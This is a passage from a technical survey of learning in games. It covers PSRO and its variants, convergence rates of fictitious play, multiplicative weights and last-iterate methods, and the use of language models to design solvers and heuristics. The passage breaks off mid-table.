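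In their second game, the method is slow even though the equilibrium is a single pair of pure policies. Each player names a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the higher number scores 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. At equilibrium, both players name n − 1. But if both begin with 0, the best response is 1, which scores 2, whereas any larger number scores only 1. The best response to 1 is 2, and the method climbs one number at a time. Starting from random numbers shortens the climb only by a constant factor on average. If players write their numbers as k binary digits, the rules need only a number of states proportional to k, but the method takes about 2ᵏ rounds. Stopping early doesn't help, because every intermediate solution loses to the next number.

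### PSRO: training the best responses

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use the same loop but train the best responses with reinforcement learning. They call the method policy-space response oracles, or PSRO:

1. Give each player one policy that acts at random.
2. Play out every combination of policies that the table doesn't yet cover, and enter the average payoffs.
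3. Run a solver on the table to get a mixture for each player.
4. For each player, train a new policy over many episodes. In each episode, draw the opponents' policies from their mixtures.
5. Add the new policies and return to step 2.

Because the opponents don't learn during step 4, any single-agent learning method can train the new policy. The table is an empirical game like those in the previous section, except that the algorithm chooses which agents to add.

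The solver in step 3 need not compute an equilibrium. As Lanctot and colleagues show, several older methods correspond to different choices of mixture:

| Opponents to train against | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| The policies currently in training | Independent reinforcement learning |
| The newest finished policies | Iterated best response |
| All finished policies equally often | Fictitious play |
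| An equilibrium of the table | Double oracle |

An equilibrium can be a poor opponent to train against. In the second round of the Rock-Paper-Scissors example, it puts all its weight on Paper, so a new policy would never meet Rock. In a larger game, an agent trained this way could fail to learn how to respond to moves the equilibrium avoids. Lanctot and colleagues therefore use solvers that give every policy at least a small probability. One is projected replicator dynamics, which raises the probabilities of policies that earn more than average and lowers the others, but never below a set minimum.

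No solver is best throughout a run. In *Self-adaptive PSRO*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compared three solvers on a matrix game. Uniform mixing lowered NashConv fastest at first but then got stuck at a high level, and switching solvers partway through gave better results than keeping one. They trained a model to choose the solvers' weights during a run, as well as the starting point and length of each best response's training.

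### The cost of filling the table

When each of n players goes from m − 1 policies to m in a round, the payoff table gains mⁿ − (m − 1)ⁿ cells. In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example with four players, ten policies each and 1,000 games per cell. Filling the new cells takes about 3.4 million games, while training one best response usually takes around 10,000. They conclude that simulation is PSRO's main bottleneck.

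With two players, filling in the payoff table can take fewer games than training best responses, because a round that brings each player to m policies adds only 2m − 1 cells. In *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) used 3,000 games per cell in Leduc poker and 100,000 training episodes per best response. With ten policies per player, the new cells therefore require 57,000 games and the two best responses 200,000 episodes. Simulation requires more games than training only once each player has 34 policies.

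One way to save simulations is to reuse the training games. When a new policy plays against an old one, the result also shows how well the old one does. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, use these results to adjust the opponent's mixture during training, so they don't need a payoff table. On Kuhn and Leduc poker, they report similar exploitability with one-fiftieth of the running time and one-tenth of the data.

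Such estimates get worse as the number of opponents grows, because each opponent plays fewer of the training games. Liu and colleagues therefore cap the number of active policies and remove one whenever a new policy would exceed the cap. To choose which one, they group policies by repeatedly solving a rough table of training results, then drop the weakest member of the lowest group. They don't simply drop the policy with the lowest average, because it might be the only one that beats a dominant opponent. The training results are partly out of date, since the new policy was still improving during those games, but they are good enough to identify a weak policy. The cap lowered exploitability compared with existing simulation-free methods.

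### Agents paired with strangers

Lanctot and colleagues also tested whether agents that learn together can play with agents from another training run. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed. They paired the first player from one run with the second player from another, and compared the pair's total reward with that of agents from the same run.

The clearest results came from Laser Tag, a grid world in which each agent sees only part of the map and scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. The first three columns of numbers are for independent reinforcement learning, where each agent treats the other as part of its environment.

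| Map | Reward with own partner | Reward with a stranger | Loss | Loss with the PSRO-like method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |

(The average rewards printed for small3 imply losses of about 61% and 13%, so the improvement there may be somewhat smaller than the paper reports.)

The last column is for deep cognitive hierarchies, a parallel approximation of PSRO. It trains a fixed number of levels at the same time, here ten, and each level learns to respond to a mixture of the levels below it. Fewer levels also helped. On small4, the loss was 15.6% with five levels and 24.6% with three. Replacing the mixture with only the top-level policy raised the loss to 14.7% on small2 and 27% on small3.

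The more general agents were slightly worse with their own partners on two of the maps. On small2, for example, they earned 28.20 instead of 30.44 with their own partners, but 26.63 instead of 20.03 with strangers. In two other grid worlds, where agents collected apples or walked to a destination, independent learners lost almost nothing with strangers, presumably because those tasks required little coordination.

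Laser Tag is not zero-sum, because the agent that gets hit doesn't lose a point. If it were, the total reward would be zero for every pair of agents, so this measure could not detect a problem. Equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are also interchangeable, so players from separate equilibria would still be in equilibrium together. The test therefore shows that training against a mixture can make agents less dependent on particular partners, but it doesn't show that PSRO found an equilibrium in these games.

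In two-player Leduc poker, which is zero-sum, Lanctot and colleagues compared their methods with neural fictitious self-play, which trains a network to imitate a player's average behaviour over time. Their methods reduced NashConv faster at first, but neural fictitious self-play eventually reached a lower value. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that it learned more accurate mixtures for situations late in a hand, whereas PSRO chooses a whole policy before the hand begins. Although PSRO and its parallel version ended further from equilibrium, they won more than neural fictitious self-play did against a set of weaker, fixed opponents.

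### Exploitability can rise between rounds

Double oracle ends at an equilibrium, but it may move further away before it gets there. McAleer and colleagues show this with a game of three policies. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy 1** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Policy 2** | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| **Policy 3** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both players begin with policy 1. The best response is policy 2, which earns 1, so NashConv is 2. After both players add policy 2, the equilibrium of the table is for both to use it. But policy 3 earns 2 against policy 2, so NashConv rises to 4. It falls to 0 only after the players add policy 3. Someone who stopped after the second round would have a worse policy than the one they started with.

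This matters because researchers almost always stop PSRO early in large games. In a continuous hill-climbing game, McAleer and colleagues found that PSRO took about five million episodes to become less exploitable than a randomly initialized policy. They also extended the three-policy example to nine policies, where double oracle becomes more exploitable in every round except the last.

Their remedy is to let each player choose a mixture of its own policies while the opponent may use any policy in the full game. In the second round of the example, the safest mixture uses policy 1 with probability 2/3 and policy 2 with probability 1/3. Policies 2 and 3 then both earn 2/3 against it, so NashConv is 4/3 instead of 4. NashConv never rises from one round to the next, because a player who gains a new policy can still use the old mixture and guarantee at least as much as before.

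In the example, policies 2 and 3 are equally good responses, but policy 2 is already in the table, so adding it again would change nothing and the method would get stuck. McAleer and colleagues therefore require a best response that isn't yet in the table whenever one is available.

Computing the safest mixture exactly requires solving a game in which the opponent can use any policy, which is impossible for large games. *Anytime PSRO*, the practical version, trains one opponent while repeatedly adjusting the mixture against it. This loses the guarantee, because a partly trained opponent may miss a weakness in the mixture. In the hill-climbing game, the mixture still rarely became more exploitable between rounds, and it was less exploitable than PSRO's throughout the experiment.

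### Weak best responses

PSRO can also stop too early because a learned response is too weak. Suppose a learner in Rock-Paper-Scissors never tries Scissors. After the second round, both players use Paper, the learner finds nothing better, and PSRO stops. The measured NashConv is 0, but the true NashConv is 2.

If we knew that every learned response came within ε of the best possible payoff, we could bound NashConv when PSRO stops because neither learned response gains anything. Either player could gain at most ε from a true best response, so NashConv would be at most 2ε. But reinforcement learning rarely comes with a known ε. As *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) points out, NashConv itself has to be estimated with learned responses in large or continuous games, and these can miss the same weaknesses that training missed.

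Even perfect best responses can be inefficient if they are pure. Arrange seven policies in a ring so that each beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and draws with the rest. The only equilibrium uses all seven equally, so a method that adds one pure policy at a time must add them all. A single policy that itself randomizes over the seven would solve the game at once. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Play PSRO*, use a similar ring of six to argue for adding mixed policies. (A ring of six also has equilibria that use only every second policy, so a method that adds pure policies could stop earlier there.)

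The method trains an extra policy in each round against the opponent's current best response, and adds its average behaviour over the round to the set of policies. The extra policy learns from games that the other policies have already played, so it takes more computation but no more games. In experiments on small poker, dice and battleship games, this often reduced exploitability much faster than adding best responses alone.

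### Choosing the policy that improves the whole set

A best response to the current mixture may not be the most useful policy to add. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that for any solver that uses only the small table, any starting policy and any number N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N policies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every policy first. Some of these games have a single-policy equilibrium that a solver with access to the full game could find within three rounds. The proof builds a different game for each solver, so it doesn't show that such failures are common.

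Their method, Global PSRO, judges a set of policies by its *population exploitability*, which is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of those policies can achieve against opponents from the full game. Each round has two phases:

1. Train several candidate policies, one against the solver's mixture and the others against random mixtures of the existing policies.
2. Estimate the population exploitability that would result from adding each candidate. Add the candidate with the lowest estimate, together with the opponent trained during its evaluation.

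One network produces all the candidates, taking the opposing mixture as an input, because training a separate network for each candidate would take too much compute. Another network produces the opponents used in the evaluation in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues gave all methods the same number of game steps, including those that Global PSRO spends on comparing candidates. The largest test was Goofspiel with 13 cards, a game in which players bid cards for prizes:

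| Method | Population exploitability after 19.2 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |
| PSRO with an equilibrium solver | 0.579 | 0.193 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.191 |
| Best alternative at that point | 0.244 | 0.132 |

The figures are averages over four runs, and they are estimates because calculating the exact exploitability in this game takes too much computation. The best alternative at both points was NeuPL with a solver called AlphaRank. NeuPL also represents all its policies with one network, so sharing a network can't explain the whole improvement. When Zhang and colleagues chose among the candidates at random, performance dropped sharply, which suggests that the selection step produces much of the gain. In Kuhn poker, a game with only three cards, the ordinary equilibrium solver did as well or slightly better. The small table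 soon resembles the full game there, so looking beyond it brings little benefit.

### Language models as solver designers and best responders

Language models can now write parts of the loop. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite PSRO's solver. AlphaEvolve has a language model repeatedly edit a program and keeps the best-scoring versions. The researchers scored each version of the solver by its exploitability on four small games, then tested the result on 14 others.

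The evolved solver ranked among the three best on all 18 games, but some of its code was unnecessary. Removing either the rule that blended in the best single policy or the rule that changed the settings over time slightly improved results on the test games. Li and colleagues kept the useful parts in a simpler solver called PM-PSRO. It repeatedly compares each policy's expected payoff with the average over all policies, adds up the differences, and assigns probabilities in proportion to the positive totals. It runs for more steps as the payoff table grows.

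PM-PSRO also ranked in the top three on every game and did slightly better than the evolved solver on the test games. These experiments used exact best responses and payoffs, so they don't show how the evolved solver performs with the errors of a learned policy or a noisy payoff table. The results also come from a single run of AlphaEvolve, and the evolved solver has no convergence proof.

Language models can produce the policies too. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) replaces reinforcement learning with a language model that writes each best response as a readable program. In *COvolve* (2026), a language model generates both players' options, which are policies for one player and environments designed to challenge those policies for the other.

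*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to heuristics, quick rules for finding good but not necessarily optimal solutions. One player chooses a program that solves problems such as packing items into bins or planning delivery routes, and the other chooses a program that generates instances of those problems. The payoff is the solver's average gap, the percentage by which its solutions are worse than reference solutions. The solver player tries to minimize this gap and the generator player tries to maximize it, so the game is zero-sum.

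In each of eight rounds, they fill the table by running every solver on every generator's instances and compute an approximate equilibrium. A language model then searches for a solver that does well against the mixture of generators, and for a generator that is difficult for the mixture of solvers. They compared the resulting heuristics with those from Evolution of Heuristics, which uses the same kind of search but trains on a fixed distribution of instances:

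| Test problems | Gap with fixed training instances | Gap with the PSRO-like loop |
|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, hard set, smallest items first | 40.02% | 12.45% |
| Bin packing, the fixed method's training distribution | 1.56% | 1.20% |
| Travelling salesman, up to 200 cities | 0.77% | 0.21% |
| Travelling salesman, over 1,000 cities | 4.20% | 3.00% |
| Vehicle routing, set X | 25.71% | 13.65% |

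The bin-packing runs show how a generator can force a solver to improve. One generator produced sequences that looked easy at first but later left awkward gaps in the bins. The next solver learned to accept a slightly worse fit early if that left more useful space for later items.

Keeping the old programs was important. When Ke and colleagues trained each solver only against the latest generator, and each generator only against the latest solver, the results were better than with fixed instances but worse than with the full loop. The full loop needs more computation per round, but it still did better when both methods had the same running time.

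The generators' scores are only as reliable as the reference solutions. For vehicle routing, a strong solver with a time limit produces the reference, so the true optimum may be lower. A generator could then score poorly because the reference solver also found poor solutions to its instances, and the equilibrium would give too little weight to problems that are hard for both solvers.

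## Learning by repeated play in two-player zero-sum games

A linear programme needs the whole payoff table. Players who meet repeatedly can instead adjust their policies from round to round, using only what their own actions earn against the opponent. These rules take little computation, and much of the training of game-playing agents builds on them. With many of them, however, the players' policies approach an equilibrium only when averaged over all rounds.

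### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play around 1950. Each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, treats these frequencies as a mixed policy, and plays a best response to it. Equivalently, each player can add up what each of their own actions would have earned against all the opponent's past actions, and choose the action with the highest total.

Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the exact pattern for Rock-Paper-Scissors. Suppose both players break ties in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors. All scores start at 0, so both choose Rock. The scores of Rock, Paper and Scissors are then 0, 1 and −1, so both switch to Paper. Each round of Paper raises the score of Scissors by 1, so Scissors ties with Paper after round 3. Under the tie-breaking order, both players choose Paper once more, then switch to Scissors in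 round 5.

| Rounds | Both players choose | Times each has played R, P, S | Scores of R, P, S | Duality gap of the frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 2 |
| 2–4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 5–9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2, −4, 2 | 0.44 |
| 10–16 | Rock | 8, 3, 5 | 2, 3, −5 | 0.375 |
| 17–25 | Paper | 8, 12, 5 | −7, 3, 4 | 0.32 |

The runs have lengths 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on, because the next action has a larger score deficit to make up each time. After t rounds, the best response to the opponent's frequencies earns the highest score divided by t. Each player could gain this amount, so the duality gap is twice that. After t = 9k² rounds the highest score is 2k, so the gap is 4/(9k), or 4/(3√t), and halving it takes four times as many rounds.

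The frequencies approach one third each, but the players never randomize. In every round they both choose the same action, and either could have won by choosing another. The gap of the actions played in each round is therefore always 2, the largest possible in this game.

### How slowly the frequencies can converge

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach the set of equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game, however the players break ties. Her argument shows only that the gap is at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)) when the players have m and n actions. With ten actions each, the exponent is −1/18, so halving the bound takes 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. In 1959, Samuel Karlin conjectured that the rate is always t^(−1/2), as in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

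Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan disproved a strong form of the conjecture in 2014. In their game, both players pick one of n numbers, and the row player earns 1 if the numbers match. If an adversary breaks every tie, the gap shrinks only at the rate t^(−1/n). But if ties are broken in a fixed order of priority, the gap in the same game shrinks at Karlin's rate, so it remained possible that only ties could cause slow convergence.

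Wang ruled this out in July 2025 with a ten-by-ten game in which no ties occur after the first round. Nine of the actions form three copies of Rock-Paper-Scissors, and the tenth only sets the starting scores. Play stays in one copy for a phase and then moves to the next. Phase k lasts on the order of k² rounds. In Rock-Paper-Scissors the highest score grows like the square root of the number of rounds, so it rises by about k in that phase. The payoffs between the copies cancel earlier progress, so each phase works like a fresh start. After K phases, the players have played about K³ rounds and the highest score is about K². Dividing the score by the number of rounds gives a gap of about 1/K, which is about t^(−1/3) after t rounds.

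In November 2026, Abernethy and colleagues proved that convergence can be slower still. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they built a game in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round, so no single rate t^(−c) with c > 0 holds for all games. The game has (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player, which is 11 for k = 3, 20 for k = 4 and 76 for k = 8. To build the game for k + 1 from the game for k, they keep the old payoffs and add 2k + 3 actions per player. One new action ends a long stretch of play in the old game, and the others reset the relative scores so that a longer stretch can begin. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

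In these games, the exponent falls like 1/√n as the number of actions n grows, whereas Robinson's bound would allow it to fall like 1/n. Nobody knows how slow the worst case is when ties follow a fixed rule. Nobody has characterized the games that have Karlin's rate either, though under certain rules for ties it has been proved for generalized Rock-Paper-Scissors and for games with positive payoffs only on the diagonal.

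Fictitious play is slow partly because of its step sizes. In round t + 1, it moves the averages 1/(t + 1) of the way towards the new best responses. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, instead choose the step that reduces the duality gap most. If both players start with Rock, the first step goes two thirds of the way to Paper, where Paper and Scissors are equally good responses. If a player then picks Paper again, the best step is 0 and the method gets stuck. Markakis and Santorinaios therefore set a small minimum step and prove that the gap shrinks like 1/t, with a constant that depends on the game. Their method must compute the gap in each round, so it is better suited to solving a known table than to players learning separately.

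### When the frequencies never settle

If a game has many equilibria, the frequencies can approach the set of equilibria without settling on any one of them. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives this example, where the entries are the row player's payoffs:

| | Left | Right | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | ¼ |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 | ¼ |

In equilibrium, the column player always chooses Safe, and the row player may choose Top with any probability from ¼ to ¾. While the row player's frequency of Top is strictly between these limits, the column player chooses Safe. This adds ¼ to each row's score, so whichever row is ahead stays ahead and the row player keeps choosing it. The frequency therefore crosses the whole interval, and the column player chooses Left or Right only after it passes the far limit. Those choices eventually reverse the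 row player's preference.

The swings also get longer. If the row player chooses only Top, the total number of rounds must triple before the frequency of Top rises from ¼ to ¾. Each swing therefore takes about twice as long as all the play before it.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It requires that neither player has a strictly dominated action, that one player's equilibrium policies fill a region of positive size within the set of that player's mixed policies, and that each of these equilibrium policies uses every action. That player's initial frequencies must also lie outside the region, as they do if the player starts with no history. Under these conditions, no way of breaking ties makes the frequencies converge to a point. Rock-Paper-Scissors has a single equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the frequencies do converge. Even in Moon's games the duality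 gap shrinks to 0, so the lack of convergence doesn't harm payoffs, but a program that runs until the frequencies stop moving may never finish.

### External regret and multiplicative weights

Fictitious play is also predictable. In Matching Pennies, an opponent who knows the rule can work out the player's next move and win every round.

External regret measures this kind of failure. It compares what a player earned with what the best single action would have earned against the same sequence of opponent policies. If the players use mixed policies xₜ and yₜ in round t, the row player's external regret after T rounds is

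Rₓ = maxᵢ Σₜ (Ayₜ)ᵢ − Σₜ xₜᵀAyₜ.

A fictitious player who loses all T rounds of Matching Pennies earns −T. Always playing the better of heads and tails would have earned at least 0, so the player's regret is at least T. A *no-regret* rule is one whose average regret, Rₓ/T, tends to 0 or below as T grows, against any opponent.

The multiplicative weights update has this property with suitable step sizes. It starts with equal probabilities and, after each round, multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with that action's payoff:

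xₜ₊₁(i) = xₜ(i) · exp(h(Ayₜ)ᵢ) / Σₖ xₜ(k) · exp(h(Ayₜ)ₖ),

where h is the step size. Suppose the opponent in Rock-Paper-Scissors uses (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), against which the three actions earn −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. With h = 0.5, the weights become 0.951, 1.162 and 0.905, so the new policy is about (0.315, 0.385, 0.300). Fictitious play would switch entirely to Paper.

To bound the regret, let Sᵢ be the total that action i would have earned so far, and let W be the sum of exp(hSᵢ) over the m actions. At the start, W = m. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality shows that ln W rises in each round by at most h times the player's expected payoff, plus h²/2. After T rounds, ln W is at least h times the best action's total. Therefore

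h · maxᵢ Sᵢ ≤ ln m + h · (total earned) + h²T/2,

and dividing by h gives

Rₓ ≤ (ln m)/h + hT/2.

The best choice is h = √(2 ln m / T), for which the regret is at most √(2T ln m). With three actions and 10,000 rounds, h and the bound on average regret are both about 0.015. With 1,000 actions, the bound rises only to about 0.037. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) notes that no rule can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T against an arbitrary opponent.

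### From low regret to equilibrium

Low regret is a statement about one player's payoffs, but in a zero-sum game two such statements add up to a statement about equilibrium. Let x̄ and ȳ be the players' average policies over T rounds, and let v̄ be the row player's average payoff. Since payoffs are linear in the opponent's policy,

Rₓ/T = max(Aȳ) − v̄.

The column player earned −v̄ on average, and the best fixed column would have earned −min(Aᵀx̄). The column player's average regret is therefore

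R_y/T = v̄ − min(Aᵀx̄).

Adding the two cancels v̄:

(Rₓ + R_y)/T = max(Aȳ) − min(Aᵀx̄).

The right-hand side is the duality gap of the average policies. If both players use multiplicative weights for 10,000 rounds in a three-action game, each has an average regret of at most 0.015, so their average policies have a duality gap of at most 0.03.

The equation holds for any learning rule, including fictitious play. After nine rounds of the Rock-Paper-Scissors example, each player has earned a total of 0, while always playing Rock, or always playing Scissors, would have earned 2. Each player's average regret is therefore 2/9, and the two regrets add up to 4/9, the 0.44 in the table.

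The proof works only because the players' average payoffs cancel. Cai and colleagues prove the same equation for larger networks of players, in which each pair of neighbours plays a two-player game, provided all payoffs in the network always sum to zero.

### Matching Pennies: the average converges, the policies move away

Nothing in the proof requires the current policies to approach an equilibrium. Let the row player in Matching Pennies choose heads with probability ½ + a, and the column player with probability ½ + b. The row player's expected payoff is 4ab. If both players adjust their probabilities at the same time, each in the direction that raises their own payoff, then

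a′ = a + hb,
b′ = b − ha,

where h includes the factor 4. The squared distance from equilibrium becomes

a′² + b′² = (a + hb)² + (b − ha)² = (1 + h²)(a² + b²).

Every step therefore rotates the pair around the equilibrium and multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + h²). Smaller steps slow this growth but do not stop it. The distance takes about 324 rounds to grow from 0.1 to 0.5 with h = 0.1, and about 32,000 rounds with h = 0.01.

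The averages behave differently. Adding up the first equation over T rounds gives the average of b as (a_T − a₀)/(hT). As long as the probabilities stay between 0 and 1, this is at most 1/(hT) in absolute value, and the same is true of the average of a. For h = 0.1, starting from a = 0.1 and b = 0, the gaps are:

| Rounds played | Gap of the current policies | Gap of the average policies |
|---|---|---|
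| 0 | 0.20 | – |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| 324 | 1.41 | 0.04 |

Soon afterwards, a probability reaches 0 or 1. If the players cut off their steps at these limits, the pair of probabilities keeps circling near the edge.

Other learning rules have the same problem as gradient steps. James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2018 that multiplicative weights drives the policies towards the boundary in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action. In the same year, Panayotis Mertikopoulos, Christos Papadimitriou and Piliouras showed that a broad family of no-regret rules cycles. The strongest poker programs are built on regret matching, which gives each action a probability proportional to its accumulated positive regret. Li and Huang report in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) that the current policies of a common version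 of regret matching can fail to converge even in a three-by-three game.

### Why neural networks make averaging hard

Averaging policies stored as short lists of probabilities takes one addition per action and round. If the policies are neural networks, however, averaging their weights generally does not average their action probabilities. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) gives this problem as one reason for wanting learning rules whose current policies converge.

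To play the average policy, one can keep every past network and draw one at random before each game, but storage then grows throughout training. The same network must play the whole game, because switching networks between moves produces a different policy. Another option is to train a second network to imitate the average, as neural fictitious self-play does, but this adds its own errors. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (Zhang and Stella, 2026) points out that an average also preserves outdated behaviour if the game itself changes during training.

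### Extragradient, optimistic and regularized updates

Three changes to the update turn the outward spiral into an inward one.

An **extragradient** update takes a trial step, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using the payoffs found at the trial point. In Matching Pennies, using payoffs from further along the circle turns the step slightly inwards, towards the equilibrium.

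An **optimistic** update avoids the second evaluation by predicting that payoffs will keep changing as they just did. It replaces the latest payoffs u with 2u − u′, where u′ are the payoffs from the previous round. Optimistic multiplicative weights uses this prediction in the exponent of the usual update.

A **regularized** update adds a pull of strength τ towards a reference policy. If the reference policy in Matching Pennies is a fair coin flip, each step multiplies a and b by 1 − τh before adding the usual change.

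| Rule in Matching Pennies | Factor on the distance per round | With h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | √(1 + h²) | 1.0050 |
| Extragradient | √(1 − h² + h⁴) | 0.9950 |
| Optimistic, in the long run | √((1 + √(1 − 4h²))/2) | 0.9949 |
| Regularized, τ = 0.1 | √((1 − τh)² + h²) | 0.9950 |

At these settings, all three repairs halve the distance in about 140 rounds.

The regularized update has an advantage in this example because its reference happens to be the equilibrium. In the game solved by hand in the previous section, the equilibrium probabilities of Top and Left are 3/7 and 2/7, or about 0.43 and 0.29. With a pull of strength 1 towards one half, the players settle at 0.46 and 0.28, where the duality gap is 0.08. To reach the true equilibrium, they have to weaken the pull over time or keep moving the reference towards their current policies, and both methods require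 tuning.

Zhang and Stella use a rule without regularization that takes a small step each round in the direction given by the map from Nash's existence proof. When payoffs are noisy, the policies get close to equilibrium, and how close depends on the noise. In a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors with slowly changing payoffs, the rule stayed closer to equilibrium than a regularized one did.

Cai and colleagues instead have each player run an ordinary learning rule in the background and play the average of the policies it has produced so far. In round t, the player therefore sees Aȳₜ, the payoffs against the opponent's average. The background rule needs Ayₜ, the payoffs against the opponent's background policy. Because payoffs are linear, the player can compute Ayₜ as tAȳₜ − (t − 1)Aȳₜ₋₁. The played policies then converge as fast as the averages do. The method works very well for tables, but it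 doesn't help with neural networks, since each player still has to compute an average.

### Rates when players see all their payoffs

The fastest guarantees assume full feedback, meaning that after every round each player learns exactly what each of their actions would have earned against the opponent's mixed policy. With this feedback, extragradient and optimistic gradient updates have a last-iterate gap of order 1/√t, and no better general rate is possible for them. The method of Cai and colleagues reaches (log d)/t, where d is the larger of the two players' action counts. *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2024) proves a nearly as fast rate of (ln t)/t for a regularized method.

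A useful convergence rate has to hold in every round. Otherwise, as Cai and colleagues observe, players could run any no-regret rule for T − 1 rounds and play the average of their earlier policies in round T. That would satisfy a guarantee about the last round without guaranteeing anything about the policies before it.

Optimistic multiplicative weights can be much faster or much slower than these rates, depending on the game. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (2024) shows that for any number of rounds, there is a two-by-two game in which the rule is still far from equilibrium after that many rounds. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) explain this slow convergence in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*. They assume a unique equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, the smallest being δ. The Kullback–Leibler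 divergence to equilibrium then shrinks geometrically, but the exponent per round is of order exp(−1/δ). The value of exp(−1/δ) is about 0.14 for δ = 0.5 and 0.00005 for δ = 0.1. The paper also proves a matching lower bound.

The slowdown comes from how the rule turns scores into probabilities. When an action's probability is close to 0, even a large change in its score barely changes the policy, so the correction that should pull the players inwards has almost no effect. If the equilibrium is close to the boundary, the players spend many rounds there.

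Other fast methods have similar conditions. In *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) use multiplicative weights with a large trial step and a small real one. They prove that if the equilibrium is unique, the gap shrinks geometrically all the way to equilibrium, at a speed that depends on the game. The rule matched or beat optimistic gradient steps in their experiments, but it isn't a no-regret rule, so it offers less protection against an opponent who uses a different rule.

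Li and Huang study a form of regret matching that takes a trial step and sets its own step size. They prove that its current policies converge to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum table, even if there are many. A geometric rate near the equilibrium requires a unique equilibrium and a final step size below a limit set by the payoffs. They could determine the final step size in 184 of 216 random games, and it was below the limit in all 184.

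### Rates when players see only their own payoff

With bandit feedback, players learn only the noisy payoff of the action they just played. Their average policies can still reach a gap of order t^(−1/2) after t rounds, but their latest policies (the last iterate) cannot if neither player sees the other's actions.

Fiegel and colleagues prove this with a family of two-by-two games. The entries are the probabilities that the row player loses:

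| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | ⅔ − ε | ⅓ + ε |
| **Bottom** | ⅓ | ⅔ |

The row player's equilibrium policy depends on ε, which may be positive or negative. But if the column player plays its equilibrium policy, choosing each column with probability ½, both rows lose with probability ½ whatever ε is, so the row player can't learn anything about ε. The row player learns about ε only when the column player deviates from equilibrium, and last-iterate convergence requires these deviations to shrink.

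If the column player deviates by s, a round provides information of order s²ε². If s shrinks like t^(−1/4), the sum of s² over T rounds is about √T, so the row player can detect ε only if it is larger than about T^(−1/4). If the players converged faster, the deviations would be smaller and the row player would learn more slowly. The rate t^(−1/4) is the best possible for guarantees that hold with high probability. If only the expected gap matters, the players can explore freely in a few rounds and play well in the rest, which improves the rate to t^(−1/3). In Fiegel and colleagues' method for this, both players explore in the same rounds, so they have to share a random number at the start.

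In *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) prove a convergence rate of t^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, that holds in every round with high probability. Both players must run the same regularized rule, whose penalty grows sharply as any action's probability approaches 0. The penalty keeps every action in use, which limits the noise in the payoff estimates. The proof also requires particular relations between the step size, the strength of the penalty and the starting point, and its constants would be large.

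The obstacle disappears when the players can see each other's actions, because they can then estimate each cell of the table separately. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a rate of d²/√t by re-solving an estimated game each time the number of rounds doubles. The players can't just discard joint policies that look bad, because they may need samples from cells far from equilibrium to learn how exploitable a good joint policy is.

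Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, improves the rate to √(d/t), the best possible up to logarithmic factors. This rate requires that the payoff table stay fixed and that both players follow the algorithm. Each player starts a phase with the policy from the previous phase and mixes in the policies of a background learner, giving less weight to rounds with unreliable estimates.

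| Feedback | Rate of the last-iterate gap | Rounds needed to halve it | Source |
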